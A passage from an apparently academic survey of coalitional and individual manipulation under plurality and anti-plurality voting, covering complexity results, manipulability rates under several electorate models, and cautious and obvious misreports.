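If the members vote one after another and can see a running count, they can do better by each vetoing whichever of B and C has fewer vetoes so far, which splits the 70 vetoes 35 to 35. If all votes have equal weight, this method succeeds whenever success is possible. With a secret ballot held on a single day, the organiser has to assign the vetoes in advance, for instance by membership number.

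Under plurality, an organiser has to know how many first places the leader has and whether enough voters prefer the chosen rival. Under anti-plurality, the organiser has to estimate how many vetoes each candidate will receive from voters outside the coalition, because any candidate the coalition neglects may win. With m candidates, the coalition may have to divide its vetoes into m − 1 groups.

### What a single voter can do

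No single voter can manipulate either rule when the winner has a clear lead, which follows from the formulas for the smallest coalition. Under plurality, f(a) − f(b) is at least 1 for every rival, so a coalition needs at least two members. Under anti-plurality, v(b) − v(a) is at least 1, and the winner's term in the formula alone requires at least two members.

Campbell and Kelly's theorem in the third section covers only profiles where one candidate has the most first places, so a misreport that produces a tie for the lead does not count against plurality.

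The hard part of the theorem is proving that a single voter can manipulate every other non-dictatorial rule that can elect every candidate. Borda's rule, for example, can be manipulated when three voters report a b c d and two report b a c d. Candidate a wins with 13 points to b's 12. If one of the two voters who prefer b reports b c d a instead, a drops to 11 points and b wins. Candidate a has three first places and b has two in both profiles, so the theorem covers both.

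Campbell and Kelly look at only some profiles because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out full protection from manipulation. They want a rule that is defined on every profile and protected on a significant part of them. They had earlier proved a similar result for profiles with a Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters and at least three candidates, always electing the Condorcet winner is the only non-dictatorial rule on those profiles that can elect every candidate and that no single voter can manipulate. Each theorem covers only profiles defined by the winner under the rule it supports, which limits its value as an argument for that rule.

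Anti-plurality has the same guarantee when one candidate alone has the fewest last places, but the two guarantees cover different profiles. If everyone reports b a c, b has the most first places, but a and b tie under anti-plurality. If one voter reports a b c and another reports c b a, b alone has no last places, but a and c tie under plurality.

Neither guarantee holds for coalitions. In Profile 1, A leads by five first places, but a coalition of six voters can overturn that lead.

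A single voter can change the result by misreporting when the sincere count is tied. Suppose three voters report a b c, b c a and c a b. All the candidates tie under both rules, and alphabetical order elects a. Under plurality, the second voter can report c b a, which gives c two first places and elects that voter's second choice instead of their worst. Under anti-plurality, nobody can gain. The second voter already ranks a last. The third voter prefers c to a and could put a last, but b would then have no last places and would win, which is the third voter's worst result.

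If a lottery breaks ties, whether a voter gains from a misreport can depend on how strongly they prefer one candidate to another. Pritchard and Wilson avoid this question by counting a misreport as a gain only if, for every k, it does not reduce the chance that one of the voter's top k candidates wins. The second voter's misreport no longer counts as a manipulation by this standard, because it makes c certain to win and so removes a one-in-three chance of electing b, the voter's favourite. Pritchard and Wilson prove that with three candidates, nobody can manipulate from a three-way tie under any scoring rule.

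When only a and b are tied and c is behind, a single voter can break the tie in favor of b. Under plurality, a voter with the ranking c b a does this by putting b first. Under anti-plurality, a voter with the ranking b a c does it by putting a last, but only if c has at least two more vetoes than a and b each have. If c has only one more, moving the veto from c to a leaves b and c tied, so the voter risks getting their last choice instead of their second.

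### Weighted votes

In some elections, voters have different weights. A shareholder may have one vote per share, and a party group in a parliament may vote as a block. A voter of weight 6 counts as six voters who must all submit the same ranking.

Computer scientists usually pose the manipulation problem in a slightly different form. They fix the ballots of everyone outside the coalition, give the weights of its members and ask whether those members can make a particular candidate, p, win. (From here on, p is this candidate, not a number of voters.) The answer does not depend on the members' true preferences. One can test whether a coalition can manipulate in the usual sense by solving this problem for each candidate whom all its members prefer to the sincere winner.

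The plurality test stays the same. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang note in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* that the coalition only has to check whether p wins when every member votes for p. If p doesn't, no other combination of the members' votes will make p win.

Anti-plurality is harder because the members have to divide fixed blocks of votes among the other candidates. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm proved in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* that the problem is NP-complete with three or more candidates. Their proof starts from PARTITION, a standard NP-complete problem in which one is given whole numbers that add up to 2K and has to decide whether some of them add up to exactly K.

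To turn a list into an election with candidates p, a and b, the proof takes these steps:

- Voters outside the coalition cast 2K − 1 vetoes against p and none against a or b.
- For each number k in the list, the coalition has a member of weight 2k.
- The coalition's total weight is therefore 4K.

For the list 1, 2, 3, K is 3. Candidate p has five vetoes, and the coalition's members have weights 2, 4 and 6. For p to win, a and b must each receive at least six vetoes. The coalition has only 12 vetoes, so it must give exactly six to each. It can do this if the member of weight 6 vetoes a and the members of weights 2 and 4 veto b. This split corresponds to 3 = 1 + 2 in the original list. If the list were 1, 1, 4, the weights would be 2, 2 and 8, which cannot be divided into two groups of 6, so p could not win.

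Doubling the weights ensures that the tie-breaking rule makes no difference. Every member's weight is then even, so a and b always receive an even number of vetoes and cannot tie with p, which has an odd number.

A fast method for every weighted anti-plurality election would therefore give a fast method for every PARTITION problem, and nobody knows of one. Checking a proposed division is easy, since it only requires adding up the vetoes. The problem is NP-complete because of this easy check and the reduction from PARTITION.

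The method of always vetoing the candidate with fewer vetoes so far illustrates the difficulty, because it can miss an equal split of the weights. With weights 2, 4 and 6, it finds the equal split if the heaviest member votes first, since 6 goes to a and then 4 and 2 go to b. If the lightest votes first, 2 goes to a, 4 to b and 6 to a, which gives totals of 8 and 4. Even starting with the heaviest can fail. Weights of 6, 6, 4, 4 and 4 divide equally into 6 + 6 and 4 + 4 + 4, but the method puts the two members of weight 6 on opposite sides and ends with 14 and 10.

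Conitzer and colleagues later showed that weighted manipulation with three candidates is NP-complete for every scoring rule except plurality, as two other teams found independently. Plurality is the exception because second place earns no points. Under any other scoring rule, the coalition has to divide its second-place points between the two rivals so that neither gets too many.

This difficulty disappears under anti-plurality if a weighted coalition only wants to stop a particular candidate. Conitzer and colleagues show that the coalition can then solve the problem quickly, whatever the number of candidates. But stopping a candidate may not improve the result for the coalition. In Profile 2, A's 70 supporters can stop B by all putting B last, but C then wins.

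Equal weights also make the problem easy when the number of candidates, m, is fixed. Only the number of members casting each kind of ballot matters, so a coalition of k voters has at most (k + 1) to the power m! possibilities to check. This number grows polynomially with k, but it is already about 128 billion for 70 voters and three candidates. The test for anti-plurality needs only a few additions.

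### Why most weighted cases are still easy

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. A rule could be NP-complete to manipulate and still offer little protection if the difficult elections almost never occur.

When a coalition's weights are small, a computer can solve even the worst cases by listing every total that some group of its members can reach. If the weights add up to 10,000, the list has at most 10,001 entries. When the coalition has few members, the computer can try every way of dividing their vetoes between two candidates. For a dozen members, there are 4,096 ways. Only coalitions with many members and very large weights can be hard to analyse, and most of those are not hard either.

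Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, tested whether a coalition could manipulate anti-plurality elections with three candidates, generating 10,000 elections for each combination of settings. In the basic experiment, each voter outside the coalition vetoed a candidate at random, and all voters had random weights. Walsh (2011), a fuller account titled *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*, covers between 36 and 196 voters outside the coalition. Walsh used an algorithm that divides numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums to find a successful manipulation or prove that none existed. Few elections needed more than one attempt at a division. The results were similar when Walsh changed the range of the weights or drew them from a normal distribution.

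Walsh explains the result by comparing p's vetoes from outside the coalition with those of the two rivals, a and b:

1. If a and b both have at least as many as p, then p wins whatever the coalition does, provided its members do not veto p. (Walsh breaks ties in the coalition's favour.)
2. If only one of them has fewer than p, every member should veto that one, and it is easy to check whether this is enough.
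3. If both have fewer than p, the coalition has to divide its vetoes. Its total weight may be less than the two shortfalls combined, in which case it cannot succeed. If the total is comfortably more, a sensible division will do.

The division is difficult only when the coalition's weight barely exceeds the combined shortfall. In a random election, the gaps between candidates vary too much for this to happen often. Walsh estimates that the probability of this falls roughly as fast as 1/2ᵏ for a coalition of k members, when k is of the order of √n. The argument is heuristic and relies on assumptions about which divisions are hard to find.

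Mossel and colleagues also give theoretical evidence, though not proof, that typical cases are easy. They prove that under a broad class of rules, including plurality and anti-plurality, a coalition's chance of being able to change the result rises smoothly as the coalition grows relative to √n. In many computing problems, the hardest cases cluster around a sharp threshold, where the answer switches abruptly from almost always no to almost always yes, and the smooth rise means there is no such threshold here. The proof assumes that voters draw their rankings independently, that every ranking is possible and that every candidate has a real chance of winning.

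Real voters are not independent, so Walsh also looked for difficult cases among elections with highly correlated votes. In what he calls a "hung" election, everyone outside the coalition vetoes p, and the coalition has exactly twice their combined weight. The coalition can then succeed only by dividing its weight in half, much as in the proof from PARTITION. The search for such a division took much longer when the largest weight had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members. For 24 members, that means weights of up to about 17 million, which is plausible if each vote is a share in a large company.

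These cases depend on an exact balance. When Walsh replaced an outside voter with one who vetoed a candidate at random, the problem became easy again, as long as the new voter's weight was similar to the coalition members' weights. If the random veto falls on a or b, the coalition has more weight than it needs. If it falls on p and is heavier than the vote it replaced, the coalition no longer has enough weight to succeed, and adding up the totals is enough to show this.

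## Estimating how often manipulation is possible

A ballot test settles whether a coalition could have gained at one particular profile. To compare two rules, researchers run the test on many profiles and count how often it succeeds. Some take the profiles from real elections, but most draw them from a model of the electorate, and the choice of model can reverse the answer. With three candidates, the manipulability rates approach these limits as the number of voters grows:

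| Model | Plurality | Anti-plurality |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture (IC) | 100% | 50% |
| Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) | 29.2% | 51.9% |
| Perturbed Culture, θ below 1/7 | 100% | 100% |
| Perturbed Culture, θ above 1/7 | 0% | 100% |

Anti-plurality is manipulable less often than plurality under Impartial Culture (IC), but plurality is manipulable less often under Impartial Anonymous Culture (IAC). The Perturbed Culture gives each voter the same reference ranking with probability θ, and otherwise a ranking drawn at random. Under this model, plurality is manipulable less often once θ exceeds 1/7.

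### What the rate counts

At a manipulable profile, some voters could see from the sincere result that different ballots would have elected a candidate they all prefer. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) therefore interprets the rate of manipulable profiles as a measure of regret after a sincere vote. It does not treat the rate as a forecast of strategic voting, especially in a large electorate, where few groups could coordinate.

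*A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, by Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson, lists what an organiser would have to do to manipulate an election: discover the voters' rankings, persuade enough of them to join, work out their ballots and make sure they cast them. The rate at which manipulation is possible does not measure any of this work, so it can be 100% even if everybody votes sincerely.

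Durand (2026) suggests in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* that regret may still undermine trust in the result.

The rate also treats all manipulations alike, including those a majority would welcome. Profile 1 from the second section counts against plurality and Profile 2 counts against anti-plurality, even though a coalition in each profile could replace the winner with the Condorcet winner.

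### Close races under IC

In a large electorate under IC, each ranking has about n/m! supporters, so an organiser can recruit plenty of voters with any ranking. The remaining problem is to find the smallest coalition that can manipulate the result. Pritchard and Wilson first write this as an integer linear program, which minimises a sum of whole numbers subject to linear conditions. One set of variables counts the coalition members with each sincere ranking, and another counts the ballots of each kind that they submit. With five candidates, 60 rankings place a given rival above the winner and 24 ballots rank that rival first, so the program has 84 variables.

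Pritchard and Wilson then show that a large electorate makes most of this detail unnecessary:

1. The supply of voters with each ranking can be ignored, because it far exceeds the gaps between candidates. Rounding to whole voters changes the answer by at most a fixed number.
2. The coalition should support the runner-up, b. Any plan that elects a lower-placed candidate also works for b if the two swap places on every ballot involved, because b starts with more points.
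3. All the members can be voters who rank b immediately above the winner, a. Such a voter can replace any other member without spoiling the plan.
4. Only b's place on each member's sincere ballot matters.

Scale the scores so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, and let zᵢ be the number of members who truly rank b in place i and a in place i + 1. A member who moves b to the top raises b's total by 1 − sᵢ, and one who moves a to the bottom lowers a's total by sᵢ₊₁. Write T(a) and T(b) for the sincere totals and M for the average total of all the candidates. The coalition can succeed if

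Σ (1 − sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) zᵢ ≥ T(a) − T(b)

and

Σ (1 − sᵢ) zᵢ ≥ M − T(b).

The first condition lets b's score reach the winner's, and the second lets it reach the average. Both conditions are clearly necessary. They are also sufficient, because the members can arrange the rest of their ballots so that no third candidate gets ahead, though this is harder to prove.

Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value and one variable for each condition in the original. Here the dual has two variables, x and y, however many candidates there are:

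maximise x(T(a) − M) + y(M − T(b)),

subject to sᵢ₊₁x + (1 − sᵢ)y ≤ 1 for each i from 1 to m − 1, and 0 ≤ x ≤ y.

The permitted values of x and y depend only on the scoring rule. For plurality, the constraints reduce to 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ 1. The maximum is at x = y = 1, so the smallest coalition has about T(a) − T(b) members, the gap between the top two.

For anti-plurality, x cannot exceed 1, but y has no upper limit. If the runner-up's total is at least average, the best choice is again x = y = 1, and the smallest coalition size again equals the gap. If the runner-up's total is below average, M − T(b) is positive, so the value grows without limit as y increases and no coalition is big enough. This matches the ballot test, which rules out any rival with more than the average number of vetoes.

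Plurality's rate therefore tends to 1 under IC. Anti-plurality's rate tends to the probability that the runner-up's total is above average. With three candidates this probability is 1/2, because the middle total is equally likely to be above or below the average of the three. Kim and Roush showed in 1996 that anti-plurality is the only scoring rule whose rate under IC has a limit below 1, as de Panafieu and colleagues note.

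### Coalition sizes and larger fields under IC

With three candidates, the average gap between the winner and the runner-up is about 0.49√n under both rules, or 49 voters out of 10,000. In elections where anti-plurality is manipulable, the average gap falls to about 0.26√n, or 26 voters, because a runner-up with an above-average score tends to be close to the winner.

Pritchard and Wilson say that one rule dominates another if, for every coalition size, it is no more likely than the other to be manipulable by a coalition of at most that size. Anti-plurality dominates plurality for every number of candidates. In the limit, the gaps have the same distribution under both rules, so all of anti-plurality's advantage comes from elections in which the runner-up is below average. No scoring rule dominates anti-plurality, because every other scoring rule is almost certain to be manipulable by a large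 enough coalition.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of candidates grows. The runner-up is below average only if the winner alone is above average. In the limit, this happens in 50% of elections with three candidates, 17.5% with four, 4.9% with five and 1.2% with six. Pritchard and Wilson call the difference between the two rules almost imperceptible by six candidates, and with ten or twenty their curves coincide. They also doubt that IC is convincing with so many candidates, because it assumes they are all about equally popular.

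Even with three candidates, the rules differ little if only small coalitions can form. When a coalition can have at most 0.25√n members, plurality and anti-plurality are about equally manipulable, since a runner-up that close to the winner is nearly always above average. When a coalition can have up to 2√n members, plurality is manipulable in nearly every election and anti-plurality in only about half.

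In 1990, Saari used a geometric model to study manipulation by small coalitions. According to Pritchard and Wilson, he found Borda's rule the least susceptible with three candidates, but not with four. Under IC, Pritchard and Wilson find Borda's rule the most resistant to very small coalitions with three or four candidates. With five or more, the most resistant scoring rule gives one point to each candidate in the top half of the ballot, rounded down if the number of candidates is odd.

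Lirong Xia showed in 2023 that, for many standard rules under IC, the rate of manipulability by a coalition of at most B voters is of the order of B/√n, capped at 1. If B stays at ten while the electorate grows a hundredfold, the chance that ten voters are enough falls to about a tenth. This is consistent with plurality's limiting rate of 100%, which is for coalitions that can grow with the electorate. Durand points out that Xia's result cannot be used to rank these rules, because it gives the same order of magnitude for all of them.

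### Electorates that lean one way

In *The vulnerability of four social choice functions to coalitional manipulation of preferences*, Lepelley and Mbih (1994) derived exact formulas for how often a coalition can manipulate a three-candidate election. Under the impartial anonymous culture (IAC) assumption, this probability approaches 7/24 (29.17%) for plurality and 14/27 (51.85%) for anti-plurality as the number of voters grows. The paper also covered runoff versions of both rules, and plurality with a runoff was the least vulnerable of the four.

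Under plurality, manipulation cannot change the winner in the 9/16 of large elections where a candidate has a majority of first places. In another 7/48, no candidate has a majority, but neither rival has enough supporters to catch the winner. The remaining 7/24 can be manipulated.

For anti-plurality, let p, q and r be the shares of vetoes against the winner, the runner-up and the third candidate, from lowest to highest. Each candidate's vetoes come from two of the six rankings, so under IAC the probability density of these shares is 720pqr. The runner-up can win only if q is below 1/3 and enough voters have a veto to move. These are the voters who rank the runner-up first, the winner second and the third candidate last, and at least a share q − p of the electorate must hold that ranking. Their share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and r, so there are enough of them with probability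 1 − (q − p)/r. Since the three shares add up to 1, this equals (1 − 2q)/r, and the rate is

∫₀^(1/3) ∫₀^q 720pq(1 − 2q) dp dq = 14/27.

The immune elections fall into two groups. In 31/81 of all elections (38%), the runner-up has more than a third of the vetoes. In another 8/81 (10%), the runner-up has no more than a third, but too few voters can help it win. Under IC, this shortage of helpful voters disappears in a large electorate, because the gap between the winner and the runner-up is small and there are many voters of every kind.

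Pritchard and Wilson explain the reversal between the models in a similar way. Wide margins are common under IAC and protect plurality well. Races are close under IC, where the risk that a coalition will accidentally promote the third candidate can protect anti-plurality, but plurality has no comparable protection.

Their exact results for 150 voters and three candidates show the reversal at almost every coalition size. They break ties by lottery and count a tie with the winner as a success.

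| Largest coalition allowed | Plurality, IC | Anti-plurality, IC | Plurality, IAC | Anti-plurality, IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8% | 14.1% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 40.8% | 15.7% | 24.8% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 41.3% | 23.2% | 39.6% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 41.3% | 28.9% | 50.4% |
| Any size | 98.2% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 50.4% |

Under IC, a coalition of 20 voters can manipulate almost every profile that any coalition could manipulate. Under IAC, about a fifth of the manipulable profiles need a larger coalition because the leads are wider.

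Anti-plurality's 41.3% under IC is well short of its limit of 50%. With 150 voters, the average candidate has exactly 50 vetoes, and a runner-up who also has 50 cannot win. This matters even more in a committee:

| Voters | Plurality, IC | Anti-plurality, IC | Plurality, IAC | Anti-plurality, IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.6% | 44.4% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| 11 | 55.4% | 41.2% | 26.6% | 47.5% |
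| 12 | 49.8% | 24.3% | 27.6% | 38.4% |

Adding one voter to a committee of 11 cuts anti-plurality's manipulability rate under impartial culture (IC) from 41% to 24%. With either size, manipulation can elect the runner-up only if that candidate starts with at most three vetoes. With 12 voters, the average is four vetoes per candidate, so a runner-up with exactly the average number cannot be made to win. Anyone applying these figures to a small committee should therefore look up the rate for its exact size instead of relying on the limit for large electorates.

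### Four and five candidates under IAC

Plurality loses its advantage under IAC when a fourth candidate is added. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy estimated the rates for large electorates by simulation, generating 8 million profiles with four candidates and 800,000 with five.

| Candidates | Plurality | Anti-plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (exact) | 29.17% | 51.85% | 50.25% |
| 4 (simulated) | 87.38% | 87.13% | 95.65% |
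| 5 (simulated) | 99.51% | 97.15% | 99.76% |

They conclude that anti-plurality performs best of the three rules with four and five candidates. With four, its lead over plurality is too small to support this. Other researchers calculated exactly how often plurality can be manipulated, and their figure of 87.28% differs from the simulation's by 0.1 percentage points. The gap between the two rules is not much larger than that error. With five candidates, anti-plurality leads by over two points, but both rules can be manipulated in almost every case.

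Plurality's manipulation rate jumps because majority winners become rare. With three candidates, two of the six rankings put a given candidate first. With four, six of the 24 do, so the candidate's share of first places is a sum of six random shares instead of two and varies less around its average. The probability that some candidate has more than half the first places drops from 56% to about 2%. Adding candidates thus makes IAC resemble IC, in which all candidates have nearly equal support.

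The simulations also show that a coalition could often elect any of the losing candidates under plurality, but usually only the runner-up under anti-plurality. With four candidates, the runner-up could win under plurality at 84% of profiles, the third-placed candidate at 74% and the last at 64%. Under anti-plurality, these figures are 86%, 23% and 0%. No coalition can elect the candidate who finishes last under anti-plurality, because that candidate has more than the average number of vetoes.

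### One favoured ranking

The Perturbed Culture differs from IC only in that one ranking is more common than the rest. Williamson and Sargent introduced it in 1967 to study whether a Condorcet winner exists. Some large elections have no Condorcet winner under IC, but under the Perturbed Culture the chance of this tends to zero as the number of voters grows, for any θ above 0. This is closer to real elections, where Condorcet winners are very common.

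Durand (2025) derives plurality's threshold in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*. Number the candidates from 1 to m in the order of the reference ranking. Candidate 1 gets first places from all the voters with that ranking and from one in m of the others, an expected share of θ + (1 − θ)/m. Only voters with random rankings can prefer a given rival to candidate 1, and half of them do. By the ballot test, the rival can win if

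(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m,

which simplifies to

θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

The threshold is 1/7 with three candidates, 1/5 with four and 3/13 with five, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of candidates grows. As the number of voters grows, the actual shares approach the expected ones, so the rate converges exponentially fast to 1 below the threshold and to 0 above it. At the threshold, the expected shares make the two sides of the inequality equal, so random variation decides whether manipulation is possible. Durand simulated this case with a million profiles for each point on the graph and conjectures that the rate converges to a limit below 1 that rises with the number of candidates.

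For anti-plurality the threshold is 1, so the rate tends to 1 as long as some voters do not share the reference ranking. The voters who do share it all veto candidate m, so their ballots do not separate the other m − 1 candidates, each of whom has an expected share (1 − θ)/m of the vetoes. The winner's lead is therefore only of order √n, even if most voters agree on the whole ranking.

Even when the gap is this small, the runner-up needs enough supporters to pass the test. Suppose candidate 1 wins and the coalition supports candidate 2. The share of voters who prefer 2 to 1 is (1 − θ)/2. Durand calculates that this coalition can supply the vetoes it needs against every other candidate and still have a surplus equal to the smaller of θ and (1 − θ)/(2m), which is positive for every θ between 0 and 1. Because the surplus is a fixed share of the electorate, it easily exceeds random variation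 of order √n in a large election. If another candidate wins, the coalition supporting candidate 1 is even larger.

With 600 voters, three candidates and θ = 1/2, on average 350 voters report a b c and 50 report each of the other five rankings. Candidate a has 400 first places, so plurality is immune to manipulation. Under anti-plurality, the expected vetoes are 100 against a, 100 against b and 400 against c. If the actual counts are 95 against a and 105 against b, then a wins, but 11 voters with the ranking b a c can elect b by putting a last. If those two counts are reversed, b wins, but 11 voters with the ranking a b c can elect a by putting b last.

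For anti-plurality with three candidates, the limiting rate of manipulability is 1/2 under IC (θ = 0) and 1 for any positive θ. IC is therefore not the worst case here, although De Panafieu and colleagues write that researchers widely regard it as one. When θ is positive, the extra vetoes against the third candidate raise the average number of vetoes above the totals of both other candidates, so manipulation can make the runner-up win.

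The jump appears only in large electorates. If θ is 1% and there are 10,000 voters, the third candidate has about 100 extra vetoes, which is only about twice the typical random variation in a candidate's count. Anti-plurality is still immune to manipulation in many elections of that size.

### Netflix and FairVote data

Durand tested the model's predictions on two datasets, one built from Netflix ratings and the other from political election data collected by FairVote. Random changes to each base profile produced several versions of it.

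| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Base profiles | 2,243 | 162 |
| Profiles tested | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| Candidates | 3 to 11 | 3 to 11 |
| Voters | 1,000 to 91,880 | 1,560 to 299,107 |

Durand charts the manipulability rates and calls anti-plurality's rate "near-maximal" in both datasets for profiles with at least five candidates. Plurality's rate is lower. With exactly five candidates, ordering the rules by rate gives largely the same result as ordering them by threshold, which is 3/13 for plurality, 1/2 for Borda's rule and 1 for anti-plurality. The FairVote profiles are much less manipulable overall than the Netflix ones, but the order of the rules is similar in both.

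This agrees with the Perturbed Culture result and contradicts the IC result that anti-plurality dominates plurality. It also differs from the five-candidate simulations under IAC, where anti-plurality had a slightly lower rate. The data are a better guide for large elections with a clear favourite, since neither IC nor IAC tends to produce one with five candidates.

The model is less accurate for anti-plurality when there are few candidates. In those cases, anti-plurality is less manipulable in the Netflix data, relative to the other rules, than expected from its threshold. The model also doesn't explain why anti-plurality is manipulable at almost the same rate as the Kim–Roush rule, which repeatedly eliminates every candidate with more than the average number of vetoes. That rule's threshold is (m − 2)/m, which is only 1/3 with three candidates.

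Durand attributes the problem to the Perturbed Culture giving the strongest candidate as many last places as every other candidate except the weakest. If voters also tended to avoid ranking the strongest candidate last, the anti-plurality winner's lead could grow in proportion to n, and a coalition would be harder to assemble. Durand suggests trying the Mallows model, in which a ranking is more likely the closer it is to the reference ranking, but expects the mathematics to be harder.

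The FairVote evidence is also weaker for anti-plurality than for plurality. Most of the elections allowed or produced incomplete rankings, and Durand filled the gaps at random. Whenever a voter left two or more candidates unranked, the veto therefore went to one of them at random, whereas the first places, which decide the plurality result, came from the voters themselves. The sample also contains few independent elections, since each base profile appears in 62 versions.

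### Finding the voters

Two rules can require coalitions of the same size but differ in how hard it is to find the members. Reyhani and colleagues imagine an organiser who knows how many voters hold each ranking but not who they are. The organiser interviews voters one at a time, in random order, until those interviewed include a coalition that can manipulate the result.

Suppose six voters have the ranking c a b and two have b a c. Anti-plurality elects a, who has no vetoes, while c has two. If two of the six c a b voters put a last instead, a and c tie. The organiser needs 18/7, or about 2.6, interviews on average to find two such voters. In the previous section's nine-voter plurality election, a has four first places and c has two. Two voters can again create a tie between a and c, but they must come from the three with the ranking b c a, and finding two of them takes five interviews on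 average.

More generally, if z voters can help and k of them are enough, the average number of interviews is k(n + 1)/(z + 1). With three candidates, z tends to be large under anti-plurality, because the useful voters are among those who veto the candidate with the most vetoes. Under plurality, a coalition for the runner-up must come from supporters of the candidate with the fewest first places.

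The effect is strong enough to reverse the ranking of the two rules in a small committee. For six voters and three candidates, Reyhani and colleagues calculate the probability that an organiser finds a successful coalition within a given number of interviews:

| Interviews | Plurality, IC | Anti-plurality, IC | Plurality, IAC | Anti-plurality, IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 10.7% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
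| 3 | 14.5% | 16.8% | 9.6% | 28.6% |
| 6 | 30.9% | 17.5% | 20.8% | 30.5% |

Under IC, plurality can be manipulated more often than anti-plurality, but an organiser who can interview only one to three people is more likely to succeed under anti-plurality. The chance of success under anti-plurality almost reaches its maximum after three interviews, while under plurality it more than doubles between the third and the sixth. Under IAC, anti-plurality is easier to manipulate however many people the organiser interviews.

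## Judging what a voter can do with little information

The ballot tests and the manipulability rates assume that manipulators know every ballot. Most voters know far less. They may have seen a poll, or may know only their own ranking and the rule. Most results on such voters concern one voter acting alone, who can change the winner only when the count is tied or nearly tied. That voter can't see the count, so has to weigh the cases where a misreport would help against those where it would backfire.

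### The cautious vote

In *Implementability via protective equilibria*, Barberà and Dutta (1982) studied voters who know nothing about the other ballots and want above all to avoid a bad result. A situation is a combination of other people's ballots. To compare two ballots, a cautious voter lists the situations in which each would let their last choice win. If one list contains everything on the other list and more, the ballot with the shorter list is better. If the lists are identical, the voter compares the situations that elect their second-to-last choice, and so on up the ranking. A ballot that no other ballot beats in this way is a protective strategy. When every voter casts one, the result is a protective equilibrium.

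In this example, one of three voters has the ranking c b a, and ties are broken alphabetically. The table gives the winner for every pair of names that the other two voters might put first (under plurality) or last (under anti-plurality).

| Names given by the other two | Plurality, vote for c (sincere) | Plurality, vote for b | Anti-plurality, veto a (sincere) | Anti-plurality, veto b | Anti-plurality, veto c |
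|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | a | a | b | c | b |
| b, b | b | b | c | a | a |
| c, c | c | c | b | a | a |
| a, b | a | b | c | c | a |
| a, c | c | a | b | a | b |
| b, c | c | b | a | a | a |

Under anti-plurality, the sincere veto allows a to win in only one situation, when the other voters veto b and c. Vetoing b or c allows a to win in that situation and three others. The cautious vote is therefore the sincere one.

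The same holds in any electorate with at least m − 1 voters. Moving your veto from your last choice, z, to another candidate, x, can only help z, so the sincere veto never has the longer list. Its list is strictly shorter because the other voters, who number at least m − 2, could between them veto all m − 2 candidates other than x and z. Then x wins with no vetoes if you veto z, but z wins if you veto x.

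Plurality gives the cautious voter less guidance. If the voter chooses c, a wins when the other two voters both choose a, or when one chooses a and the other b. If the voter chooses b, a wins when the other two both choose a, or when one chooses a and the other c. Neither set of cases contains the other, so the cautious voter rules out only a vote for a and can vote for either b or c.

Barberà and Dutta's characterisation of anti-plurality, described in the third section, came out of this work on cautious voters.

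Merlin and Naeve (2000), in *Implementation of Social Choice Functions via Demanding Equilibria*, consider uninformed voters with the opposite attitude, who try to maximise the chance that their favourite wins. In the table, such a voter should vote sincerely under plurality, because a vote for c elects c in every situation where a vote for b does, and in two more. Under anti-plurality, this aim doesn't settle whether to veto a or b, because each veto elects c in one situation where the other does not.

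### Obvious misreports

Troyan and Morrill proposed a simpler test in 2020. They assume people know only the range of results each possible report could lead to. A misreport that can sometimes help is obvious if its best possible result is better than the best from telling the truth, or if its worst is better than the worst from telling the truth.

Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, applied this test to voting with at least three voters, at least three candidates and a fixed tie-breaking order. If each voter approves k candidates and the most approved candidate wins, obvious misreports exist exactly when

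n ≤ (m − 2)/(m − k).

Under anti-plurality, k is m − 1, so they exist when n ≤ m − 2. Under plurality, k is 1, so the right-hand side is less than 1 and they never exist.

The problem already arises with three voters and five candidates, a to e. Three vetoes leave at least two candidates unvetoed, and the alphabetically first of these wins. Candidate e can therefore never win, so a voter with the ranking b c d a e wastes their veto by casting it sincerely. If they veto e, the winner is a, b or c, depending on the other two vetoes, and the worst case is a. If they veto a instead, the winner is b, c or d, and the worst case is d. A cautious voter in Barberà and Dutta's sense would also veto a, since e loses either way and the veto can at least stop a. For a voter with the ranking d b c a e, vetoing a also improves the best case, from b to d.

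The voter in this example can block a candidate outright, as every voter can under anti-plurality when candidates outnumber voters. Aziz and Lam prove that a voter needs a power of this kind to have an obvious misreport, but the power does not guarantee one. With four voters and five candidates, a single veto still blocks a candidate. The sincere ballot's worst case is now the voter's fourth choice, which wins if the others veto the top three. A voter who vetoes anyone but their last choice risks a worse result, because the others can veto the remaining three candidates and make the last choice win.

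How many voters have an obvious misreport when n ≤ m − 2? Only the first n + 1 candidates in the tie-breaking order can ever win. A voter has an obvious misreport if their last choice is not among these and they do not rank the last of these n + 1 below all the others. For a random ranking, the probability is

(1 − (n + 1)/m) × n/(n + 1).

With three voters, this gives 15% for five candidates, 61% for 21 and 65% for 30. Aziz and Lam found the last two figures by generating a million random rankings for each case. Their practical example is a small committee that awards a prize and breaks ties in favour of the oldest candidate. A member can veto the oldest candidate, who would otherwise probably win, rather than a candidate with no chance of winning.

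Plurality easily passes the test because, with three or more voters, the others can elect anyone by agreeing, so every ballot has the same best case and the same worst case. Borda's rule, instant-runoff voting and every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner also pass. Aziz and Lam point out, though, that plurality is generally thought to be among the easiest rules to manipulate.

### Regret after the result

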